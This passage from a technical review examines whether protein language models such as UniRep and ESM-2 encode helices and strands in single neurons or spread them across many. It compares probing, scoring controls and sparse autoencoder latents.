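1. Divide the proteins into three sets with no family in more than one. Write candidate labels from the first, choose among them on the second and score the winner once on the third. Scoring on unseen data is already common practice. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing polysemantic neurons in text models, does so with the same kind of correlation. But, as when picking a unit, the set used for choosing among candidates can't also supply the final score.
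2. Draw the scoring proteins at random from the whole set, without regard to their activations, and include every residue. Weak and zero activations then count as often as they occur.
3. Predict the activations from the label and the sequence, and leave out the neuron's number.
4. Score each neuron again with labels from other neurons in the same layer. The real label should do clearly better. If many of the borrowed labels do almost as well, the labels are probably too generic, as "negative GRAVY" would be.
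5. Compare the score with the best rule that ignores the label, such as one based on position in the chain, and with the scores of labels for random directions and for a network with random weights.

Repeating the labeling on resampled data can show whether a label depends on the particular proteins used. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) introduces a version that gives each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one. For proteins, the resampling should use whole families, for the same reason as with the confidence interval for unit 341. If a neuron's set contained "helix", "leucine-rich" and "membrane protein", it would be premature to call it a helix neuron.

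For helix and strand labels, the third step can use DSSP instead of a text model if the proteins' structures are known. For a helix label, the predicted activation is 1 for each residue that DSSP assigns to a helix and 0 for the rest. A text model that reads only the sequence has to infer where the helices are, so a low score could reflect errors in that inference rather than a bad label.

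## How structural information is spread over many neurons

A network can encode helices as a pattern over many neurons, each only loosely related to helices, without having a single helix neuron. UniRep's unit 341, with its correlation of 0.33, would be typical of the neurons in such a pattern.

### Features, directions and neurons

In an invented example with two neurons, A and B, a helix raises both activations by 1, while burial raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. A is at 1 in both an exposed helix and a buried strand, so A's activation alone doesn't distinguish them. If half of all residues are in helices and half are buried, independently of each other, each neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.71 with helices. But the average of A and B is exactly 1 in helices and 0 elsewhere. In this distributed representation, the helix signal is a direction in the plane of the two activations,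 running diagonally between the neurons' axes.

Two features fit into two neurons without interfering. Superposition begins when there are more features than neurons. A third feature, such as belonging to a binding site, can't be at right angles to both of the others, so the directions have to overlap. The most even arrangement puts 120 degrees between them:

helix = (1, 0), burial = (−½, √3/2), binding site = (−½, −√3/2)

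The activation of A now serves as the helix score. It is 1 for a helix alone, ½ for a helix with one other feature, and 0 or less without a helix. A threshold of ¼ therefore works unless all three features are present, in which case they cancel out and the residue looks as if it had none. Superposition causes more of these errors when features are common. If the other two features are independent and each occurs at 10% of residues, the threshold misses one helix residue in 100, but if each occurs at 40%, it misses about one in six.

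*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes three neurons in one layer of a text model that respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else tested. Sharing neurons suits phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at a given word. It suits helices less well, since they cover about a third of residues and often coincide with burial and other features. In small artificial networks, common and important features tend to get dimensions of their own, which is a reason to expect a separate direction for helices in a protein model. That direction could still run diagonally across many neurons, as with A and B.

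How likely a direction is to line up with a neuron depends on the kind of neuron. ReLU, an activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The two results differ, so the axes of an MLP layer affect what it computes, and a feature that needs its own threshold is best represented by its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call such axes a "privileged basis". The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions, so its features have little reason to line up with single coordinates. Quirks of training can produce exceptions, and ESM-2's outlier coordinate 1542 may be one.

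### How weak units add up

Suppose k units each correlate with helices at r. Let y be the helix label, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the same rescaling, the activation of unit *i* is

xᵢ = r y + √(1 − r²) eᵢ

where eᵢ is everything else that drives the unit. It has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the label. If these noise terms are also uncorrelated with one another, averaging the units leaves the signal r y unchanged but shrinks the variance of the noise to (1 − r²)/k. The average therefore correlates with helices at

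r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k) = √k · r / √(1 + (k − 1) r²)

With r = 0.33, ten units reach 0.74.

Real units probably share some of their noise. If every pair of noise terms has correlation c, the variance of the noise averaged across k units is (1 − r²)(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. Adding more units never reduces this variance below (1 − r²)c.

| Units averaged | Independent noise | Noise correlated at 0.1 | Noise correlated at 0.3 |
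|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Upper limit | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

If the noise in different units has a correlation of c, averaging any number of them works no better than averaging 1/c independent units. With a correlation of 0.1, that limit is ten units. Amino acid propensities are an obvious source of shared noise. Units that correlate with helices because they respond to helix-forming amino acids will all activate too strongly at an alanine in a loop and too weakly at a glycine inside a helix, so averaging them doesn't remove those errors.

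A trained readout can do better than a plain average because it can give units different weights, including negative ones. Suppose one unit responds to helices and to some unrelated property, and a second unit responds only to the unrelated property. Subtracting the second from the first removes the unrelated property and leaves the helix signal, even though the second unit isn't correlated with helices. Selecting only the units most correlated with helices can therefore leave out units that would improve the readout, and a large weight in a readout doesn't mean that the unit tracks helices.

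### What linear probes recover

A linear probe learns one weighted sum of a layer's activations for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Rives and colleagues trained such probes to predict DSSP's eight labels on 15,297 protein structures and tested them on folds absent from the probe's training data. Their best model, ESM-1b, gave 70.6% accuracy. The same kind of transformer with random weights gave 41.3%, and a profile of which amino acids occur at each position in related proteins gave 48.0%. Holding out only families instead of whole folds raised ESM-1b's score by half a percentage point, so little of its accuracy depended on close relatives in the probe's training data.

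Joeres, Senatorov and colleagues (2026), in *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models*, probed every layer of more recent models, again with DSSP labels. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect predictions. With two classes, it equals the Pearson correlation between predicted and true labels. These are the scores for the best layer of some of the models:

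| Model | Three classes (MCC) | Eight classes (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| ProGen2 medium | 0.588 | 0.480 |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 0.635 | 0.516 |
| ESM-2, 150 million | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| ESM-2, 650 million | 0.780 | 0.673 |
| ProtT5 | 0.787 | 0.678 |
| ESM-C, 600 million | 0.791 | 0.683 |
| ProstT5 | 0.821 | 0.733 |

If 40% of residues are coil, 35% helix and 25% strand, and the probe predicts the classes in those proportions, an MCC of 0.780 corresponds to about 86% accuracy. The estimated accuracy for unit 341 alone was 48%.

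ProstT5's score is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from sequences alone, because its training also included structures. ProGen2, like UniRep, processes the chain in one direction. This may be why its medium version scores below the smallest ESM-2 despite being far larger, though the models also differ in other ways. All the scores are probably a little high, because Joeres and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the same data on which they report its score.

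In most models, secondary structure became steadily easier to predict from each successive layer, with at most a small drop at the end. Joeres and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between predicting secondary structure and the training task, since both require a prediction at every residue. Properties of whole proteins were usually easiest to predict from earlier layers. A search for helix neurons that covers only one middle layer may therefore examine the wrong layer.

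### The best single units in ESM-2

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) give the most direct figures on single units. They studied one layer in each of two ESM-2 models, using helix and strand annotations from Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of UniProt. Using half of the proteins, they picked the 512 units whose average activation differed most between annotated residues and other residues of the same proteins. They fitted a one-unit classifier to each, chose the best by cross-validation, and scored it once on the other half. They therefore didn't select and score a unit on the same data, which could have inflated unit 341's score. However, they split the data by protein and not by family, so related proteins could appear in both halves.

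The last row of this table adds the three-class linear probes of Joeres and colleagues for the same two models.

| Readout | ESM-2, 8 million | ESM-2, 650 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best MLP neuron for helices (AUROC) | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Best residual-stream coordinate for helices (AUROC) | 0.624 | 0.601 |
| Best MLP neuron for strands (AUROC) | 0.659 | 0.601 |
| Best residual-stream coordinate for strands (AUROC) | 0.619 | 0.627 |
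| Linear probe on a whole layer, three classes (MCC) | 0.635 | 0.780 |

The best helix neuron in the small model has an AUROC of 0.692, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 by the conversion used for unit 341. That is about as good as unit 341, and no better than a running average of helix propensity would be. The best neuron in the larger model scores 0.638, barely above the roughly 0.62 that the current amino acid's propensity alone would give. Amino acid composition could explain the performance of all these units.

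The annotations make the units look somewhat worse than they are. UniProt takes them from experimental structures, so a helix in a part of the protein that nobody has solved counts as "not helix". But the same layers contain neurons that match other annotations far better. In the small model, the best MLP neuron has an AUROC of 0.968 for SH3 domains, a common protein module, and 0.977 for disulfide bonds. (A neuron that simply detected cysteine would do well on disulfide bonds.)

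Secondary structure is easier to read from a whole layer of the larger model than of the smaller one, but the larger model's best single neurons are worse at detecting it. The method may explain part of this decline. Hinjos and Urcelay tested layer 4 of 6 in the small model and layer 18 of 33 in the large one, while the linear probes used each model's best layer. Their first selection step also favored neurons with large activations, and it kept 512 of 1,280 MLP neurons in the small model but only 512 of 5,120 in the large one. This step could easily have excluded a reliable neuron with small activations.

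The decline could also be real. Gurnee and colleagues describe how a larger text model can replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, it may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting instead of one for all words in capitals. A larger protein model could likewise have separate neurons for helices that cross membranes, helices on the protein's surface and the first turn of a helix. Each would be precise but miss most helix residues, so its AUROC for helices in general would be low. Larger text models concentrated features in fewer neurons on average, but the concentration hardly changed for parts of speech, which are perhaps the closest counterpart to secondary structure.

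Looking at which neurons are active together can show whether each neuron responds to its own kind of helix or the neurons represent helices in superposition. In the first case, a given helix should activate one of these neurons. In superposition, it should activate several at once, and each should also respond to things unrelated to helices.

MLP neurons outperform residual-stream coordinates only in some comparisons, although they were expected to have the advantage. They do better for helices in both models, but the best coordinate does better for strands in the larger model. Averaged over all 110 annotations tested, MLP neurons score 0.877 and coordinates 0.833 in the small model. In the large model, MLP neurons score 0.850 and coordinates 0.872, even though there are four times as many MLP neurons to search. A possible reason is that the coordinates contain more information, because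 they add up contributions from all earlier layers.

Hinjos and Urcelay also trained a second network to model the distribution of ESM-2's residual-stream vectors. One unit of this network detected helices in the small model with an AUROC of 0.782. Its only input was the vector at that residue, so the vector must contain more information about helices than any one of its coordinates shows alone. For strands, the best such unit scored 0.748. A probe using latents from a sparse autoencoder for the same layer did not match that score with ten latents but did with 20.

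### Probes that may use only a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues introduced sparse probing to test how many of a layer's neurons a good readout needs. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. They trained these probes for over 100 text features, lowering k from 256 to 1 to see where performance fell. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose ten neurons out of 2,560, which is too many to test, so researchers usually rank the neurons by some measure of importance and take the top k.

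Villegas García applied the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. The task was to identify which residues belong to a death domain, which consists mainly of a bundle of six alpha helices and occurs in proteins that control cell death and inflammation. For each layer, Villegas García trained a logistic regression on all 2,560 residual-stream coordinates and ranked the coordinates by the absolute value of their weights, then trained new regressions on only the top k, for k up to 50.

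Classification was already good with a few coordinates, and adding more brought diminishing gains until it was almost perfect with all of them. Performance peaked near layer 24 of 36. At that layer, the three top-ranked coordinates (2208, 2430 and 2125) visibly change inside the domain when plotted along a protein. Villegas García concludes that no single neuron encodes the domain, but that a small group contains most of the information.

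The evidence for this is thin because the probes were trained on the residues of one protein and tested on those of only one other. A layer has more coordinates than most proteins have residues, so a probe on the full layer could fit nearly any labeling of the training protein, and its weights would partly reflect chance. Success on the second protein shows that the probe found a real pattern, but with only two proteins, that pattern could be the domain's composition or its position in the chain. It is also unclear whether the reported scores are F1, as in the thesis's description of the method, or accuracy, as in the caption of the results. Accuracy can be high even when a probe misses a short domain entirely.

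The task doesn't test for helices either, because it labels the loops between the six helices as part of the domain and helices elsewhere in the protein as outside it. A perfect helix detector would mislabel both. Secondary structure could therefore be spread over many more coordinates, even though a small group of them recognizes one protein family.

Early saturation is also weaker evidence of concentration than it looks. By the pooling formula, if independent units each have a correlation of 0.33, their combined correlation is 0.74 for ten units and 0.93 for 50. The curve flattens even though every unit carries the same amount of information. Showing that the information sits in a few coordinates would require showing that random sets of the same size do much worse.

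### What the probe itself contributes

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this in which they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech and trained the probe on those labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

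On the text model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network with 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity. Low selectivity leaves open what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

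The control task doesn't carry over directly to proteins. English has many thousands of words to memorize, but proteins have only 20 amino acids, and a model's internal vectors usually show which one is present. Almost any linear probe could learn a random label for each amino acid. Even a good probe, with 86% accuracy on real secondary structure and nearly 100% on the control, would have a selectivity of about −14 percentage points.

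Two papers on text models raised related objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. Leucine would likewise always be labeled "helix" or always "strand", whatever its context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe scored 74% on a control task, although there were other reasons to consider it selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that representations can't help a probe predict random labels. They can help if they identify the word, and protein models' vectors identify the amino acid.

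A better control is designed around the shortcut the probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text models, where position was the likely shortcut in its setting. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can beat it only by distinguishing those states. For secondary structure, one could shuffle the labels among all leucines, all alanines and so on, which preserves each amino acid's propensities but breaks the link between label and context. The gap between the real and shuffled scores would measure how much the probe detects beyond residue type. To test for memorized local patterns, one could give a random label to each of the 8,000 possible triplets of neighboring amino acids.

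As another check, Rives and colleagues tested an untrained transformer with random weights. It scored 41.3% with a linear probe and 56.8% with a deep neural network on top, though on a different test set. The deep network also raised the score for evolutionary profiles from 48.0% to 71.2%. The deep network evidently learned a good deal of structure prediction by itself, so the linear probe's gain from 41.3% on the untrained transformer to 70.6% on the trained one is more convincing evidence of what the language model learned.

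### Good probes and good rankings

Even a well-controlled probe can be unreliable for identifying which neurons matter. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) evaluated the quality of a probe separately from the quality of the ranking used to choose its neurons. They used three methods to rank the 768 coordinates of a multilingual BERT by importance for grammatical properties such as tense or gender. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one. They then gave two kinds of probe the top k neurons from each ranking, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

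In almost half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones and random ones beat reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe with random or deliberately bad neurons beat the other probe with its own best neurons, sometimes because the winning probe memorized words and sometimes because the losing probe was based on assumptions that didn't fit the data. A sparse probe's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that its neurons were well chosen.

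In the death-domain experiment, the same kind of regression both ranked the coordinates and scored the ranking. Testing reversed and random rankings, and adding a second kind of probe, would show how much the choice of coordinates matters. The thesis does not describe first putting all coordinates on a common scale, which would also help because a coordinate with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

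Antverg and Belinkov also compared the rankings by changing the selected neurons inside the model. Their simplest method, which ranks neurons by the difference between class averages, usually did worse than the others in probing but was best at finding neurons that affected the model's predictions. The information a probe can read therefore only partly overlaps with the information the model uses.

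### Removing the best neuron and probing again

A sparse probe can miss important neurons because, when two neurons carry the same information, a probe that already uses one gains nothing from adding the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the rest. The same procedure tests whether a supposed helix neuron carries information that other neurons don't.

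Researchers can rank the neurons on one set of protein families, then use another set to compare the best neuron alone, all neurons, and all except the best, as in the sentiment experiments. They can then remove the best neuron, retrain, find the best remaining neuron, and repeat. The score should drop sharply at the first removal if helix information is mainly in one neuron, and decline slowly if it is spread over many.

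In the pooling model, ten units with independent noise and correlations of 0.33 jointly reach 0.74, and removing any one of them leaves 0.72. If one of the ten instead correlates at 0.90, the best weighted sum reaches 0.92, and removing that unit lowers it to 0.72. Because the score after removal is the same in both cases, only the size of the drop shows whether there is a dedicated neuron. Removing the sentiment unit caused only a tiny drop, even though the unit was highly accurate by itself.

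In the residual stream, it makes more sense to remove a direction than a coordinate. If *w* is the probe's weight vector for helices and *h* the vector at a residue, one replaces *h* with

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

and trains a new probe on the result. Suppose that deleting any single coordinate hardly matters, but that deleting this one direction brings the new probe down to chance. The model then has a single helix signal that happens to run diagonally across many coordinates. If the new probe still works well, the information occupies several directions, perhaps because the model represents different kinds of helix separately.

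## Sparse features compared with neurons

Training a probe to find a helix direction requires helix labels. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from a layer's activations without labels, and researchers then check what each of its latents responds to. Several studies of protein language models report that latents have clearer meanings than neurons. The evidence is fairly good for protein domains but much weaker for helices and strands.

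### Training a sparse autoencoder

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, write a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the vector *x* at one residue as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The constant vector b and the dictionary vectors dᵢ are the same for every residue. Only the activations fᵢ(x) vary, and an encoder computes them from *x*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

Training adjusts all of these vectors and constants to minimize, on average over residues,

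‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term makes every activation costly, so most latents end up at zero for any given residue. The dictionary vectors need a fixed length, because otherwise the network could dodge the cost by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

In the earlier example of three features squeezed into two neurons, an ideal dictionary would contain the helix, burial and binding-site vectors. The vector for a buried helix is (½, √3/2), the sum of the helix and burial vectors, so those two latents would be active. But this vector is also the exact opposite of the binding-site vector. If activations could be negative, the autoencoder could reconstruct it with the binding-site latent alone, at −1, which would use fewer latents but misrepresent the residue. The ReLU prevents this by keeping activations at or above zero.

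Simon and Zou trained their autoencoders on 5 million protein sequences, using the residual stream after each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each autoencoder expanded 320 coordinates into 10,240 latents. To check the reconstructions, they replaced the original vectors in ESM-2 with them and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, compared with replacing the vectors with zeros. By this measure, the reconstructions preserved at least 98% of each layer's contribution.

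A latent is a direction in ESM-2's residual stream combined with a threshold. Researchers find it by training a second network after ESM-2, so it is not a unit of ESM-2 itself. If latents match helices better than neurons do, that is evidence that ESM-2 represents helices across many neurons rather than in a single one.

### Latents and neurons in InterPLM

Simon and Zou compared latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot annotations, such as binding sites, domains and disulfide bonds. They ran the same comparison on "neurons", their term for the 320 residual-stream coordinates of each layer. They did not test MLP neurons.

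They scored each match with a modified F1. Their latent 7653 shows why they changed the usual definition. It is active at just two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall per residue is 0.011, so its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count precision by residue and recall by domain:

precision = active residues that have the annotation ÷ all active residues

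recall = annotated domains with at least one active residue ÷ all annotated domains

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With recall counted by domain, latent 7653 has a recall of 1. A unit counts as matching a concept if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. This standard is loose because a unit that is active somewhere in every domain passes even if almost two thirds of its active residues lie outside the concept.

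The preprint reports up to 2,548 matching latents per layer. The version that *Nature Methods* published in 2025 reports up to 2,309, according to *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants.

| | Coordinates | Latents, preprint | Latents, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 46 | 2,548 | 2,309 |
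| Matches ÷ units | 14% | 25% | 23% |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 143 |

(The last column assumes that the dictionary stayed the same size.) There are 50 times as many matching latents as matching coordinates, but also 32 times as many latents as coordinates overall. The share of latents that match is therefore only about 1.6 times the share of coordinates that match.

The share of latents that match a concept may be lower than 2,548 out of 10,240, or about 25%. Simon and Zou also report in the preprint that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of latents. The two figures probably differ because the first counts pairs of a latent and a concept, as the methods describe, and some concepts overlap. For example, "Transit peptide, mitochondrion" and "transit peptide, any" are separate entries, so one latent for mitochondrial transit peptides could count twice. The share of distinct latents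 with a match would then be below 20%, compared with at most 14% for coordinates.

The difference in the number of concepts is harder to explain away. If a layer's 2,309 matches were spread evenly over 143 concepts, or about 16 latents for each, a random sample of 320 latents would still cover about 57 concepts. Real matches are surely less even, which would lower this number, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to fall by nearly three quarters to reach the 15 concepts matched by neurons.

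Other details of the comparison favor the latents. Simon and Zou rescaled each coordinate so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, then tried thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. These thresholds suit latents, which are zero at most residues, but they can suit coordinates poorly. For example, a coordinate might range from −10 to 10 but stay between −2 and 2 at nearly every residue. After rescaling, most residues would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the two lowest thresholds would mark almost every residue as active and the highest would mark almost none. A coordinate whose value falls where a concept is present cannot match that concept, however reliable it is. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose latents best matched Swiss-Prot on part of the first set of proteins, but the coordinates went through no such selection.

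A fairer baseline would include MLP neurons and set thresholds for both high and low activations. It would also include 10,240 random directions in the same layer, to show how much of the gain comes from having more directions to search. These changes probably wouldn't close the gap in concepts completely, but I expect they would shrink it.

### Helices and strands among the matched concepts

Simon and Zou tested Swiss-Prot's annotations for helices, strands and turns, among other annotations. None of the three appears in the appendix listing the concepts matched to latents or neurons. About two thirds of the entries are protein domains. The closest to secondary structure are coiled coils (helices wound around each other), a beta-hairpin motif and the beta barrel of one family of transport proteins.

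This absence is probably due more to the annotations than to the model. Most Swiss-Prot proteins have no experimental structure and therefore no helix annotations, so even a perfect helix detector would be scored as having many false positives. With a recall of 1, it could reach an F1 of 0.5 only if at least a third of all helix residues in the sample had annotations. Simon and Zou found a similar gap in the annotations with latent 939, which activates on a short motif called the Nudix box. One protein that strongly activated it had no Nudix box annotation in Swiss-Prot, but another database confirmed that the motif was there.

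Restricting the test to proteins with known structures would create the opposite problem. Helices would be so common that a latent active at every residue could pass. A latent active at a single residue in each helix and nowhere else could also pass, with a perfect score of 1, even though it would miss most helix residues. AUROC with DSSP labels avoids both problems.

Some latents seem to follow larger structural patterns. Three latents with similar dictionary vectors all matched the transport proteins' beta barrel, a sheet of strands rolled into a cylinder. Latent 1503 responds almost exclusively to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they are also active in other barrels. Latent 8386 responds to a beta helix, in which short strands wind into a coil, across proteins with different functions. That makes protein family a less likely explanation, though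 the repeating sequence of a beta helix could be enough to activate the latent.

Simon and Zou also had Claude describe 1,200 latents and use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. But they chose the test proteins to cover the whole range of activations, which inflates the correlation. Claude also predicted only each protein's maximum activation, not where in the protein it occurred.

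According to the abstract of the revised *InterPLM* preprint, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 yields substantially more interpretable concepts than the small one, but the best single neurons for helices and strands were mostly worse in the larger model. Both results would make sense if larger models stored more features in superposition, but neither tests that directly.

### Autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

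To test whether the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of its weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new latents matched individual amino acid types, but none matched any of the biological concepts.

This is good evidence that the domain and binding-site latents come from training. It doesn't show whether latents are better than neurons, because the control changes the model, not the type of unit. The control is also weaker for helices than for domains, because even a latent that detects only alanine will correlate with helices. A helix latent would have to beat the best one from the shuffled network, just as unit 341 would have to beat the best unit in a random UniRep.

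Heap and colleagues found that latents from random text models got labels about as accurate as those from trained models, which is a less reassuring result. The two findings are compatible, because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to label correctly, whereas no single amino acid can reproduce the annotations that Simon and Zou used. Model size may also matter. In the text models, the gap between trained and random networks was clearest at 70 million parameters and narrowed toward 7 billion, and Simon and Zou's control used a model with 8 million.

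Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield interpretable latents: the input may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve, or the random network may amplify that structure. Protein sequences have a sparse structure because each residue is exactly one of 20 types.

They also found a measure that did separate the networks, the entropy of a latent's activation over words. For proteins it would be

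H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on amino acid *a*. A latent that is active only at proline scores 0 bits. An on/off detector for the eight helix formers can't exceed 3 bits, while a perfect helix detector would score about 4.1, close to the maximum of 4.3. In trained text models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as latents came to depend less on single words. In random ones it stayed low. The measure would be a cheap first filter for helix latents, although a running average of helix propensity would also pass it.

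### Latents for parts of a helix

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed report of secondary-structure latents. They used the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and enforced sparsity differently. Their encoder keeps the *k* largest activations at each residue and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no penalty term. For their analysis of latents across layers, they used 4,096 latents with *k* = 64.

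They found several narrow helix latents rather than one generic one. Some were active at the start of a helix, others only in buried helices or only in helices of a certain length. One was strongly active in the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and only marginally active in similar helices elsewhere.

They then trained linear probes to predict helix, strand or other from the latents, on the same benchmark that Rao and colleagues used. In most layers, these probes were more accurate than probes on the original vectors. The encoder computes the latents from those vectors, so it can't add information. But each latent has its own threshold, so a probe can add up separate detectors for buried helices, long helices and helix starts. This is harder to do with a single weighted sum of the original coordinates.

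At layer 16, the five latents with the largest weights for helices were active almost exclusively in helices. At layer 4, the top latent for helices detected proline, which probably served as evidence against a helix. A latent can therefore rank first for helices without tracking them. Adams and colleagues conclude that early layers lack a general helix feature, which would also explain why probes do worse there.

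The evidence for the individual latents is weaker than for the probes. Adams and colleagues interpreted latents from the proteins that activated them most, and they chose which layers to discuss partly by how interpretable the latents seemed. Top examples can be misleading for latents, just as they can for neurons. Scoring latents among residues of the same type would test whether the "buried helix" latent, for instance, is more than a detector of leucine in surroundings that favor helices.

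ESM-2 could still have a general concept of a helix despite the narrow latents, because the training method favors narrow latents. Suppose the model represents "helix" and "beta-lactamase" as two perpendicular directions, and a residue has both at strength 1. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. One latent that points diagonally between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. With the top-*k* method, it takes up one place instead of two. Training therefore tends to create a special latent for beta-lactamase helices, and the general helix latent does not activate on those helices. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may increase it.

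Absorption would keep a general helix latent from activating on helices in protein families that have their own latent. It could also explain why, in the small ESM-2 model, a probe needed between 10 and 20 latents to detect strands as well as one unit of Hinjos and Urcelay's network.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a design that should reduce the problem. Its "Matryoshka" autoencoders, trained on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, have nested dictionaries. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the vector by itself, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. The small group has too few latents to represent every family separately, so it is more likely to keep general features. If ESM-2 has a general helix direction, it would most likely appear in the innermost dictionary.

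Settings matter in ordinary autoencoders too. Adams and colleagues found that a smaller *k* or a larger dictionary produced more latents specific to one protein family. The number of helix latents found in a model therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's settings, whereas the model's neurons are the same under any settings.

### How much neurons explain without decomposition

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, agree with Simon and Zou that sparse features are more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons. This held for every autoencoder they trained and for their transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a layer's output from its input. An MIT news article about the study, *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, gives the example of expanding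 480 neurons to about 20,000 nodes. The residual stream of the 12-layer ESM-2 has width 480, so these neurons are probably residual-stream coordinates as well.

MLP neurons come off better. Pomerants and colleagues could match many of them in ESM-3 and ESM-C to amino acids or groups of similar amino acids without any autoencoder. They also tested how few neurons the task of completing repeats requires. Starting from the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for the task, they kept only the most important neurons in each layer and gave all the others the values they take on an altered sequence. They scored the result as

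faithfulness = (L(kept) − L(none)) ÷ (L(all) − L(none))

where L is the average log probability of the correct amino acid with the kept components, with none or with all of them intact. In ESM-3, about 3% of the neurons per layer were enough for a faithfulness of about 80%, compared with 85% before they removed any neurons.

For this task, the MLP neurons already give the fairly sparse description one would want from an autoencoder. This doesn't contradict Simon and Zou, who tested coordinates rather than MLP neurons. Most of the neurons that Pomerants and colleagues could interpret respond to amino acid types, the only kind of concept that autoencoders also recover from a shuffled network. Autoencoders may be needed only for more complex concepts, such as domains and binding sites.

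Even for domains, a single neuron can score well on one metric and badly on another. In the same small ESM-2 model, Hinjos and Urcelay found an MLP neuron with an AUROC of 0.968 for SH3 domains. If one residue in 1,000 belongs to such a domain and activations are normally distributed, a threshold that catches 90% of those residues would also catch about 9% of all others. Only about 1% of the residues above the threshold would then be in SH3 domains, so the neuron would fail Simon and Zou's test by a wide margin. For helices, single neurons did poorly even by AUROC.

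### Latents that mix concepts

*ProtSAE* (2025) reports that latents in ordinary protein autoencoders can also be polysemantic, with a single latent mixing several biological concepts. To address this, it uses annotations during training rather than only afterward. It forces designated latents to be active for designated concepts and rescales them so that the reconstruction stays accurate.

Training latents with structure labels makes them cleaner but changes what they are evidence of. If researchers trained a latent to respond to helices, its success would show that the layer contains helix information, which linear probes have already shown. It wouldn't show that the model has a separate helix feature, because the labels helped to create the latent. Ordinary autoencoders avoid this circularity because they are trained without labels, but their latents are less clean.

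Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, describe finding cohesive and reliable latents at scale as an open challenge. They check each latent against more than 20 sources of annotation and align the local structures around its active residues. The alignment is particularly relevant to helices because it could confirm helices that Swiss-Prot doesn't record.

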